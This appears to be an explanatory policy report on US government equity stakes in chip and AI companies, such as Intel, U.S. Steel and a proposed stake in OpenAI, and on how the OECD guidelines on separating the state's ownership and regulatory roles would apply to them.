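# Separating the State's Role as Owner from Its Role as Regulator of AI Companies

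## How a government can come to own part of an AI company it regulates

A government can influence a company as its owner or as its regulator. An owner holds shares, votes on who runs the company and takes part of the profit. A regulator makes and enforces rules for a whole industry, whoever owns the firms in it. Governments have often done both at once in railways, telephone networks, electricity and banking. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, advises them to give the two jobs to different bodies.

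Because of AI, the advice to separate the state's roles as owner and regulator has become topical, especially in the United States. The federal government became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In 2026, senior officials discussed taking shares in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, while the administration was also deciding when OpenAI and its rival Anthropic could release their newest models.

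### Shares, votes and rules

A government that holds 10 percent of a company's shares owns a tenth of the company and has a claim to a tenth of its profits and assets, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). By contrast, a loan is money the company has to pay back, and a grant is money the government gives away, usually with conditions.

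Shareholders can make money by receiving dividends, which are profits the company pays out as a set amount per share, or by selling their shares after the price rises. Young technology companies seldom pay dividends, so a shareholder in an AI developer is mostly betting that the share price will rise.

Shares usually carry votes, which shareholders use to elect the board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive. A shareholder with more than half the votes controls the company. One with a minority stake of, say, 5 or 10 percent has to persuade others, unless a contract or a special class of share gives it extra rights.

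A regulator's powers come from statutes, so it doesn't need to own shares in a company to demand information, impose fines or withhold a permission the company needs before it can sell. For American AI developers in 2026, the most important permission concerned exports. The Commerce Department runs the country's export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go abroad or to foreign nationals.

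Because the power to own and the power to regulate have different origins, one government can easily end up with both. A state keeps its authority over an industry when it buys shares in one of the companies, and it may buy into an industry it already regulates unless a law forbids the purchase. In the American case, the departments responsible for ownership and regulation also answer to the same president.

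Governments acquire shares in companies in several ways, and the best known is rescuing a company in trouble. In October 2008 Congress created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program, through which the Treasury became a shareholder in banks and carmakers. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) treats that episode as the only earlier time the federal government held corporate equity at scale. Congress assigned oversight of the money to a special inspector general who reported every quarter, an oversight panel, and the Government Accountability Office, which conducted ongoing audits.

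Other governments have bought into young AI companies directly. China has done so for more than a decade, partly through state-backed venture capital funds, and its shares often carry decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The briefing cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had raised both state and private venture money. The state invested first in 71 percent of them, which may have served as a signal to private investors. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026.

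The American cases follow three other routes. The U.S. government got its Intel shares by converting a subsidy, OpenAI has floated the idea of giving the government shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that companies would pay in stock.

### What the federal government already owns

Intel was due to receive grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories in the United States. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned that money into equity, taking 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

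Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by early July 2026, amid a broad rally in chip stocks. At that price the government's stake would have been worth over $40 billion. The administration has presented this unrealized gain as a windfall for taxpayers, and it probably helps explain why officials found the idea of AI shares attractive a year after the investment.

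The table combines the Congressional Research Service's examples, as of August 28, 2026, with the percentages that CSIS gives.

| Company | Federal interest | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares, for $8.9 billion | Held since August 2025 |
| MP Materials, a rare earth producer | 15% of the shares | Held since 2025 |
| xLight, a developer of lasers for chipmaking | $150 million | Final agreement |
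| Nine quantum computing companies, among them IBM | $2 billion | Letters of intent, May 2026 |
| Seven semiconductor companies, among them GlobalFoundries | $874 million | Letters of intent, July 2026 |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share, which carries vetoes over certain decisions | Condition of its sale to Nippon Steel in 2025 |

The Congressional Research Service counts the quantum and July 2026 chip deals as equity investments, but the Commerce Department announced them as letters of intent. Such letters normally come before a binding contract, so the government may not yet have received shares for some of that money. The service also lists a looser arrangement, in which Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in return for permission to export chips.

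The federal government's equity portfolio has grown quickly. After a nuclear power deal in October 2025, CSIS counted $10 billion committed in exchange for equity, most of it in Intel. In July 2026, Fortune put the total at $27 billion. No single law authorizes all of these deals. According to *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, the administration has taken equity in more than a dozen companies by using the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act and by converting agency loans into shares. Fortune notes that Congress has not set up watchdogs for the new holdings like those it created in 2008. The magazine also quotes Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who in August 2025 likened the Intel stake to "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state-owned investment fund.

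These companies make chips, magnets, steel and quantum computers. None is a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### OpenAI's offer

The proposal for a federal stake in an AI developer came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He first pitched it to Trump in early 2025 and raised it with senior officials again in the spring of 2026, according to anonymous sources in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the June 2026 article that first disclosed the talks. The discussions centered on companies giving up shares voluntarily. The returns might then go to the public, for instance as a payment to every household.

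OpenAI had published a milder version in April 2026, in a policy paper titled *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It recommended a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. The fund could hold diversified long-term investments in AI companies and in the many ordinary firms that adopt the technology. OpenAI said policymakers and AI companies should work out together who would put in the first money. Such a fund might own very little of OpenAI, or none.

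On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported a more specific version, in which OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at roughly $42.6 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share of its equity to a common fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. He had reportedly taken the idea to Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and had also spoken with Sanders.

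It is hard to judge how serious the offer was. The Financial Times called the discussions conceptual and early-stage, and a person familiar with them told Axios that they were "very preliminary". Some investors who spoke to Axios saw the idea as a publicity exercise or an attempt to win the administration's favor. OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times.

The other developers showed little sign of joining in. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in June that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, and an unnamed source told Reuters the same in July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Neither denial was a company statement. Tom's Hardware reported that Google and Meta had given no indication that they would take part. Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns the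 developer xAI, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to the account carried by CTV News.

There is also a legal obstacle. Congress had already approved Intel's grants, and the administration changed how it paid them. OpenAI has no comparable grant to convert into equity. Axios and the Financial Times reported that a deal with the AI developers would probably, or at least possibly, need an act of Congress.

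A gift to Washington might also lead other governments to ask for one. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters to expect other jurisdictions to "demand analogous arrangements as a condition of market access". If they did, several governments could each own part of the same American company while also regulating it.

### The Sanders bill

On June 18, 2026, Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require AI companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of each company immediately afterwards. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government. Existing holders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued stock,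 including to employees, it would owe the Treasury a matching amount, so new shares would not dilute the public's half.

The tax would cover many companies besides the few frontier developers. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A conglomerate would first have to split off its AI business, and only that business would owe the tax.

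A new seven-member commission inside the Treasury would manage the shares, vote them and name directors to the companies' boards. The president would appoint the members, with Senate approval, from lists that congressional leaders draw up. The fund could not sell the shares or bail out a failing AI company.

Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year. At that valuation, this would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American, which matches Sanders's estimate of the annual payment. Because the fund is not allowed to sell its shares, the cash would have to come from company dividends, and many AI firms are not yet profitable. Sanders partly conceded this problem to reporters, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

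Trump and Sanders both talk about giving the public a share in AI wealth, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) compared their plans in June. Trump was discussing voluntary stakes that would bring in money, and he told reporters that through them "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Sanders wants voting power at least as much as the money, so that the public can "stand up and say no" to developments that would harm it.

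### Federal power over model releases

During the stake talks, the administration used its regulatory power over both OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, over concerns that they lacked proper safeguards. The order aimed to keep the technology from foreign nationals. Tom's Hardware described the controls as the first that the United States had applied to an AI model rather than to hardware. Anthropic responded by disabling the models worldwide, for most of June according to Tom's Hardware. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

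Later that month, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. Lutnick reportedly warned Altman against releasing the model without prior approval. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, noted that the government had stepped up its oversight of new models but that review remained voluntary. However, a rival had just lost its best products to a government order, so OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Axios wrote that in early July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Altman said the process was not quite "optimal".

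The talks about shares and the decisions about releases overlapped. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported, citing the news site Semafor, that senior officials had discussed equity in the major AI companies before the dispute over Anthropic's models began. The Financial Times published its story on the 5 percent offer six days after OpenAI put off its launch.

The Commerce Department handled both investment and regulation. It made the Intel investment, signed the letters of intent with the chip and quantum companies, and imposed the controls on Anthropic. Its secretary warned Altman about GPT-5.6 and, according to the Financial Times, was one of the three people in the administration with whom Altman had discussed the 5 percent stake.

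State officials also regulate these companies. In July a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI. A federal shareholding would not make those states owners, and their officials do not answer to the president.

### The position in December 2026

The U.S. government has disclosed no shareholding in any frontier AI developer. The Congressional Research Service included none in its examples of federal stakes in August, and it noted that as of July the White House had released no details of its talks with the companies. No agreement had become public by early December. The examples are a selection, and the government discloses little about its newer stakes, but a holding worth tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI or Anthropic would be difficult to hide, especially in a company that has sold shares to the public.

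The Senate referred the Sanders bill, S. 4825, to the Finance Committee the day it was introduced, and in August the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still showed that referral as the last action. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it did not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it would lapse, and Sanders would have to introduce it again. The Congressional Research Service noted that if the bill passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

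AI companies have gone public faster than either the talks or the bill has advanced. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic broke that record on November 19 by raising $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its value was $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to the headline of Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Alphabet and Meta had been public for years. Of the developers that the Financial Times and Reuters associated with Altman's proposal, ordinary investors can now buy shares in all but OpenAI on an exchange.

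OpenAI expects to follow with its own IPO in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in early November (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December 1 the company was aiming for the first half of that year and trying to raise up to $20 billion privately before then, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had sought more in September, but investors were less interested than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

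These listings give governments another way to acquire a stake. Before a company lists, a government can generally get shares only from the company or its existing investors, or by passing a law that compels the transfer. Afterwards, an agency with the legal authority and the money could buy shares on the open market without the company's consent. Five percent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the valuation it is now seeking, up from $42.6 billion when Altman's offer became public. Five percent of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion at its opening value.

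## What the OECD Guidelines ask governments to keep apart

A government that acquires shares in an AI developer has to decide which officials will vote them. The main international advice on that choice is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which ministers from member countries revised in 2024. It covers state-owned enterprises (companies that a state owns or controls).

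### From 2005 to 2024

In June 2002 an OECD steering group on corporate governance asked a working group of member governments to draw up good practice for state-owned companies. When the OECD published the first edition of the Guidelines in 2005, many governments had recently opened telephone, electricity and railway markets to competition while keeping part of the old monopoly. New competitors often needed access to the monopoly's network, and the officials who set the terms of access could be working for the monopoly's owner. The OECD singled out these network industries as ones where the state was likely to be both owner and regulator.

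The 2005 OECD Guidelines recommended "a clear separation between the state's ownership function and other state functions" that affect state companies, especially market regulation. The OECD (2015) kept the sentence unchanged but moved it to a chapter on state-owned enterprises in the marketplace, as Guideline III.A. The 2024 revision was the first to change the sentence, and the functions to be kept separate from ownership now include "market regulation and policy-making".

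Each guideline has an annotation in which the OECD explains its reasons and suggests methods. The annotation on separation has changed more than the rule. In 2005 the OECD wanted "full administrative separation" of ownership and market regulation. In 2015 it wanted the separation to be legal as well as administrative, with the two jobs given to different offices with different legal powers. The 2024 text adds policy-making and calls for "complete and transparent separation" of all three responsibilities. It is less exact about the means, so governments have more freedom to decide what makes a separation complete.

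The OECD said it revised the Guidelines in 2024 partly because state companies were growing in size and strategic importance. In 2023, 126 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue were state companies, up from 34 in 2000, according to the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024).

The guidelines are not legally binding. The OECD's governing council recommends that member countries, including the United States, and non-members that choose to adhere "take due account" of them. It specifies the outcomes it wants and leaves each government to choose the laws and institutions to achieve them. Domestic law takes precedence. Pressure to comply comes mainly from other governments, through a working party that reviews individual countries and will next report on implementation in 2029. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2021) describes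 the guidelines as the only instrument of their kind with multinational endorsement.

### Player and arbitrator

In its annotation to III.A, the OECD says that a state becomes both "a major market player and an arbitrator" when it makes policy for a market, regulates it and owns a company competing in it. The OECD believes the resulting conflicts of interest do not help the company, the state or the public. It calls separating ownership from regulation a "fundamental prerequisite" for fair competition between state and private companies. It presents this as agreed good practice and cites no studies for it in the annotation.

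The OECD's *Safeguarding State-Owned Enterprises from Undue Influence* gives the example of a ministry that answers for a state company's profits and also sets the prices the company may charge. If the ministry sets a high price, the profits look good at customers' expense. If it sets a low price to please voters, the company loses money, and private competitors have to match a price that earns them no return. Outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry chose the price as a regulator or as an owner.

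The annotation separates four roles that a state can play toward a company: owner, regulator, policy-maker, and customer or supplier. The OECD notes that enforcement becomes awkward when a regulator must act against a company that its own government controls. It recommends that the bodies regulating an industry be separate from those that own companies in it. Under this recommendation, a transport ministry could hold shares in a steelmaker unless it also regulated steel or bought a lot of it. The U.S. Commerce Department's roles as owner and regulator do overlap in the chip industry, although the government's minority stake may not make Intel a state-owned enterprise.

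A policy-maker decides what the government wants from an industry, such as more domestic production or lower emissions. The 2024 revision put this role into the rule itself because governments often use their own companies to deliver policy. If one department both wants more chip factories at home and votes the state's shares in a chipmaker, its goals become hard to tell apart. It can justify a factory's losses on national security grounds, or justify the company's decision to cancel the factory by pointing to the higher return. The OECD accepts that state companies may have public goals, but it wants the government to publish those goals and set them as company objectives through the body that manages the shares, rather than have a friendly director press for them in the boardroom.

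Finally, the state can be a company's customer or supplier. The OECD recommends keeping ownership away from any part of the administration that might be a client or main supplier of the company. A department that buys from a company in which it holds shares has a reason to favor that company over other bidders. Governments would find this advice hard to follow with AI developers, because almost any department might use a general-purpose model. On a strict reading, few existing departments could hold the shares, so a government would need a specialized body to hold them.

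### Appearances and coordination

The OECD tells governments to take account of "both perceived and real conflicts of interest". It does not argue the point at length, but elsewhere in the annotations it says that explaining the state's different roles to the public increases confidence in how the state manages its companies. Perceived conflicts also matter in practice because outsiders see a regulator's decisions but seldom its motives. If a regulator licenses the state's company and turns down a rival, it may have sound technical grounds, but the rival cannot easily check them. Bias is just as hard to prove, so a government that waited for proof would seldom act.

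If the U.S. government had already owned 5 percent of OpenAI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Anthropic would have had reason to wonder whether that stake had influenced the decision. This would be true even if the safety concerns had been exactly the same.

A test based on appearances has a weakness, because any company that loses a decision can claim to perceive a conflict. The OECD sets no general threshold for how serious a conflict must be. Its advice on company directors comes closest. It warns against "excessive" conflicts, inherent or perceived, which implies that a government can tolerate minor ones.

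The OECD says separating the two roles "need not prevent necessary co-ordination between the relevant bodies", and gives policy coherence as one aim of co-ordinating. A state would waste money, for example, if its environmental regulator were closing coal plants while its ownership agency was urging the state power company to build more. The OECD also suggests that governments consult ministries and regulators when they write their ownership policy, which sets out why the state owns companies and who manages them.

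The OECD does not define "necessary", so each government has to draw the line between consulting and directing. A regulator can tell the ownership body about a planned industry-wide rule, but if the ownership body can get the rule changed to protect its dividend, the separation has failed, even if different bodies hold the two roles.

### Rules for the owner

Three supporting rules make separation more practical. In the first, Guideline II.D, the OECD recommends that a government make clear who exercises its ownership rights and put them all in one body, the "ownership entity". If that is impossible, a designated body should coordinate the ministries that hold shares. This advice is firmer than in 2005, when the OECD wrote only that a coordinating body or, "more appropriately", centralization might help to identify the owner.

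Centralizing ownership takes the state's shares away from the ministries that write rules for each industry. In its report on undue influence, the OECD argues that full centralization will probably separate the two functions automatically, because a government committed to the reform is unlikely to choose a powerful regulator as the owner. The possible exception is the finance ministry, which in many countries owns banks and also helps regulate financial markets. The Dutch finance ministry has a central ownership unit, but an outside entity manages the commercial banks that the Netherlands nationalized in the financial crisis. The government wanted to keep politics out of running the banks and to make its plan to sell them credible.

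The OECD warns that pooling the state's shares under one agency can make matters worse where the rule of law is weak. A corrupt government would then have to capture only that agency to influence every state company.

The second rule concerns company boards. Under Guideline II.C, officials may serve as directors if they are competent, but they should not "take part in regulatory decisions concerning the same SOE" (state-owned enterprise). Read literally, this would not stop an official on one chipmaker's board from deciding on a competitor's export license. The broader advice on conflicts of interest would have to cover that case. The OECD also wants to keep politicians off the boards of companies whose operating conditions they can materially influence, and to make former politicians who had such influence wait before joining.

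This would matter little at Intel, where the government has no board seat. But the commission in the Sanders bill would have to check whether the people it named as directors also had a role in regulating the same companies.

The third rule is that the state, as a shareholder, should learn no more about a company than its shares entitle it to know. The OECD also calls for strict limits on how far officials who sit on boards may share what they learn there. An AI regulator that tests unreleased models could learn about a company's next product months before investors do. If the regulator told the ownership body, the state could buy or sell shares before other investors found out. The rule applies to the state only as a shareholder, so the regulator could still use its statutory powers to demand the test results.

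### How governments organize ownership

The latest survey by the OECD sorted 55 jurisdictions by how they manage their state companies.

| Arrangement | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone performs the ownership role | 6 | Sweden, Italy, South Korea |
| One body holds a large portfolio and others hold the rest | 11 | Norway, Finland, France |
| A central department coordinates the ministries that hold the shares | 12 | United Kingdom, India, New Zealand |
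| Two ministries share the ownership of each company | 7 | Australia, Brazil, Switzerland |
| Two or more bodies each own a separate portfolio | 4 | China, Belgium |
| Many ministries each own companies | 15 | United States, Canada, Germany, Japan |

The OECD counts the first three rows together and reports that 29 jurisdictions, or 53 percent, now have a centralized or coordinated model, up from 41 percent in 2021. But in 12 of those 29, individual ministries still formally hold the shares. Only 17 have moved all or much of their portfolio to a central body.

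The dispersed model in the last row has also become more common, rising from 17 to 27 percent. The OECD attributes the increase partly to governments moving away from good practice and partly to countries new to the survey. Hungary, Ireland and Poland were in the centralized or coordinated groups in the 2021 classification, reproduced in the OECD's report on undue influence, but are now in the dispersed group. The United States was not in the earlier classification. It has acquired its new stakes since the 2024 survey under several different laws, which gives no reason to move it to another row.

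These numbers show who holds the shares, not whether a country complies with Guideline III.A, because a country with dispersed ownership can still have regulators that ministers cannot instruct. The OECD says that in such a country separation depends on strong internal divisions within each ministry or, ideally, on autonomous regulators. Separating ownership from policy-making and regulation is harder there, though, and Chartered Secretary's *OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024), a summary of the survey in an Indian professional journal, lists this difficulty as the main concern about dispersed ownership. It also reports that a quarter of jurisdictions have no formal ban on elected politicians serving on the boards of state companies, even if none do so in practice.

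Many governments have not written down who is responsible for what. The OECD found that 23 of the 49 jurisdictions with data had no overall ownership policy, among them Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom.

Even a legal requirement does not guarantee results. A 2011 Philippine law requires a "clear separation" of functions for state companies. Yet according to BusinessWorld, the OECD found that the country's competition authority had not taken enforcement action against these companies, although it has the power to investigate them. This is hard to interpret because the companies may have done nothing to justify a case.

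### Sweden and Norway

Sweden is one of the six jurisdictions in which a single body performs the ownership role. Its parliament gave the government a mandate to manage state companies actively, with long-term value as the overall objective. The government then explained how it would do so in an ownership policy, which it reviews regularly. According to the OECD, the 2020 edition made the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation the main manager of the state's companies and set out how the government should choose directors and set financial targets. When the state wants a company to perform a public task, the policy provides for a public policy assignment with its own targets, so that the company's owners can judge its profits separately from its public work.

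This arrangement keeps most shares away from the ministries responsible for particular industries. It does less to separate ownership from policy-making, a separation the OECD added to its rule in 2024, after the 2020 policy. A ministry of enterprise and innovation, as its name suggests, has views on how industry should develop. Finland instead placed its shares in the Prime Minister's Office, mainly to create a unit independent of regulatory functions, according to the OECD.

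Norway has a large central portfolio, but other ministries also manage shares, so it relies more on limiting what each minister can do as an owner. Norway's government described the system to the OECD in 2021. Ministers administer the state's shares and answer for them to the parliament, the Storting. They have authority in a company only at its general meeting, where shareholders vote. The meeting can legally instruct the board, but the state seldom does this because it blurs the line between owner and management. Directors who disagree with an instruction can resign.

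The Norwegian rule on directors is stricter than the OECD's. Officials cannot join a company's board if their ministry or agency regularly deals with matters of material importance to that company or its industry. The OECD's wording would disqualify only officials who take part in the regulatory decisions. The Norwegian rule covers every official in the ministry or agency, and decisions about a competitor could count as well.

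The OECD notes that Norway also separates commercial and political goals by dividing its state-owned companies into two groups. Companies that mainly compete with others are supposed to earn the highest possible return over time in a sustainable way. Those that do not compete have public policy goals. Neither this division nor the rule on directors would stop a ministry from voting the state's shares in a company whose industry it also oversees. To prevent that, Norway would have to move the shares to another ministry or give the regulatory powers to another body.

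Norway's parliament, the Storting, has more control over the size of the state's shareholdings than Congress has had over the recent American deals. A Norwegian minister cannot buy or sell shares, or take part in a transaction that changes the state's stake, without a parliamentary resolution authorizing it. A minister therefore could not have turned a grant into shares, as the Trump administration did with Intel, without the Storting's approval.

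## Which government shareholdings the OECD rule covers

The OECD's rule on separating ownership from regulation is meant for state-owned enterprises, so a government that acquires shares in an AI developer has to work out whether the company has become one. This is easy when the state owns most of the shares, but most of the US government's stakes are much smaller or come with unusual rights. The OECD tells governments to judge such holdings case by case.

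### How the OECD defines control

The OECD considers a company state-owned if the state directly owns a majority of it. A smaller or indirect holding counts only if the state also has control. The state has control if it is the ultimate owner of most of the voting rights, or if it has "an equivalent degree of control" through another arrangement.

Such an arrangement has to give the state "decisive influence" over the company. The OECD's examples include:

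- the power to appoint the chief executive or a majority of the board
- vetoes over matters important enough to give the state decisive influence
- a shareholders' agreement that lets a minority holder control the company
- long-term use of all or most of the company's assets
- in exceptional cases, a contract that gives the state decisive influence over commercial decisions

The definition sets no minimum percentage. A state with 1 percent of the shares could have control if it also has the right to choose the chief executive, while a state with 30 percent and no special rights might not. The OECD also adds together the holdings of state bodies that act in concert, so a government could not avoid the rule by splitting a 60 percent stake between two ministries.

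### Holdings the OECD leaves out

Governments own many shares through pension funds and asset managers. If a government has assigned its votes in a company to such an investor and has no other control over the company, the OECD does not treat the company as state-owned. The diversified fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 could fit this exclusion if outside managers voted its shares.

The OECD also normally excludes companies that a government owns or controls "for a limited and well-defined duration" because of a bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The U.S. government took temporary controlling stakes in carmakers in 2008 (Fortune, 2025). A rescue fits the exclusion best if the government sets an end date at the outset. The AI proposals would not qualify, since OpenAI has offered its shares voluntarily and Sanders would tax companies whether or not they were in trouble.

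Finally, the OECD does not normally count influence that a state has through "bona fide regulation" when deciding whether a company is state-owned. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, which most shareholders could not have achieved. This did not make Anthropic a state-owned enterprise, provided the controls were a genuine attempt to regulate. A company could count as state-owned if a government used its licensing powers to run the company's business, because that might not be "bona fide" regulation.

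### Intel

The Commerce Department holds the federal shares in Intel and votes them. Intel (2025) described the stake as passive, without governance or information rights. The full contract, which the company published with Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, requires the department to make its shares count toward the quorum at shareholder meetings. The department must also vote for every nominee and proposal that Intel's board recommends and against all others.

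Commerce may vote as it wishes on proposals that would:

- make Intel violate the agreement
- materially harm Intel's ability to comply with the agreement
- end or materially harm Intel's relationship with the federal government

Commerce also never has to vote in a way that breaks the law. The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is probably the broadest, because it covers dealings with any federal department. For example, a proposal that Intel stop making chips for the military could free Commerce to vote against the board. The voting clause does not specify who decides whether an exception applies.

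The government also received warrants, which let it buy more shares at a fixed price. Commerce can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips, falls below 51 percent within five years. It could then buy about 240 million shares, roughly another 5 percent of the company, at $20 each. At Intel's share price in early July 2026, Commerce would have paid $4.8 billion for shares worth more than $22 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. This gives Intel a strong reason to keep at least 51 percent of the foundry, though its board remains free to sell.

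The Intel agreement does not give Commerce control in the OECD's sense. Commerce has 9.9 percent of the votes, appoints no directors and usually has to vote with the board. If anything, the agreement gives Intel's directors more power over the company's other shareholders. A letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Banking Committee, complained that the deal would "empower and embolden the board" and leave the government with no voice in how Intel was run.

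### The U.S. Steel golden share

The term "golden share" dates from the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to keep a say in the British state companies it was privatizing. U.S. Steel's golden share came from a national security review. Trump required a national security agreement before Nippon Steel could complete its purchase of the company (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*).

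The agreement is not public, according to the law firm Weil, but U.S. Steel summarized the government's rights in a press release. The president can appoint one director and veto certain decisions, including cuts to committed capital. Fortune (2025) reports that U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to close factories, move production or jobs abroad, change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate overseas.

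U.S. Steel's charter, quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump by name while he is president. At other times, the Treasury and Commerce departments must consent, S&P Global reported. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) delegated the consent rights in November 2025 to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade. He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. The companies had promised an "independent" director. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but the OECD's definition of an independent director excludes civil servants.

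Whether the golden share gives the government control is debatable. Nippon Steel owns the company, and the government cannot choose the chief executive or most of the board, set prices or order new investment. But decisions about which plants to run are central to a steelmaker's business. The argument for control became stronger in September 2025, when Trump used the golden share to stop a planned shutdown in Granite City, Illinois (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel*). The administration could reply that the vetoes are regulation because they are conditions of a national security review. That is harder to defend for a right that is written into the company's charter and comes with a board seat.

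If the golden share gives the government control, the current arrangement conflicts with the OECD's rule. Kimmitt leads the part of Commerce that investigates whether foreign companies are selling steel and other goods in the United States at unfairly low prices. He can therefore both veto U.S. Steel's plant closures and oversee cases against its foreign competitors.

### Five percent of OpenAI

Neither OpenAI nor the administration has announced terms for a federal stake. How the OECD's test would apply depends on the rights attached to the shares.

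In the first case, the government receives 5 percent of OpenAI in non-voting shares. It would have a claim on profits and could sell the shares if the terms allowed, but it could not vote on directors or mergers. Without some other right, such as a veto, it would have no control, so OpenAI would not be a state-owned enterprise.

In the second, the shares carry votes and the government also names one director. That director would see board papers, perhaps including plans for unreleased models, and could try to persuade the other directors. But one director is not a majority of the board, so OpenAI would still fall outside the OECD's definition unless the government could also veto major decisions or choose the chief executive.

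The OECD advises that officials on a company's board should take no part in regulating it, but this advice covers only state-owned enterprises. A Commerce Department official could therefore follow the letter of the advice while sitting on OpenAI's board and helping decide when the company may release a model, although American ethics laws might still prevent this.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders's bill would give the government exactly 50 percent of each class of a company's shares. Many technology companies have given their founders shares with extra votes. The government would get half of those too, and so would hold half of all the votes.

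A company half owned by the government would have a weak argument that it narrowly fails the OECD's main test because half is not a majority. A shareholder with half the votes can block any proposal that needs a majority, and will usually win a vote if some of the other shareholders stay away. The government's share could also grow, because under the U.S. Senate bill a company's stock buybacks would not include the government's shares. If a company with 200 million shares, half of them federal, bought back 10 million from private investors, the government's share would rise to 52.6 percent. A company that underpaid the tax would face a penalty based on a rate of 60 percent.

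The commission managing the shares would have to elect as many directors as its votes allowed. It would also have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability, along with financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders told reporters that commissioners could work to stop decisions leading to widespread job losses, according to Roll Call.

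The bill would therefore make many AI developers state-owned enterprises, and the OECD's rule would apply in full. A separate commission would hold the shares, which would keep them out of the hands of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the commission would also make policy on jobs and safety through the companies' boards, so ownership and policy-making would still be mixed.

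American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also warns that federal directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies, which could lead those companies to act alike. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals and requires it to publish its voting record every quarter. The forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every federal director had the same instructions.

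### Financial interest without control

The OECD's test measures power over a company. It does not measure how much money the government stands to make.

| Holding | Control in the OECD's sense | Government gains if the company's value rises |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 9.9% with restricted votes | No | Yes |
| U.S. Steel golden share | Arguable | No, if the share carries no equity |
| OpenAI, 5% without votes (hypothetical) | No | Yes |
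| OpenAI, 5% with one director (hypothetical) | No | Yes |
| Sanders bill, 50% with votes and directors | Yes, in practice | Yes |

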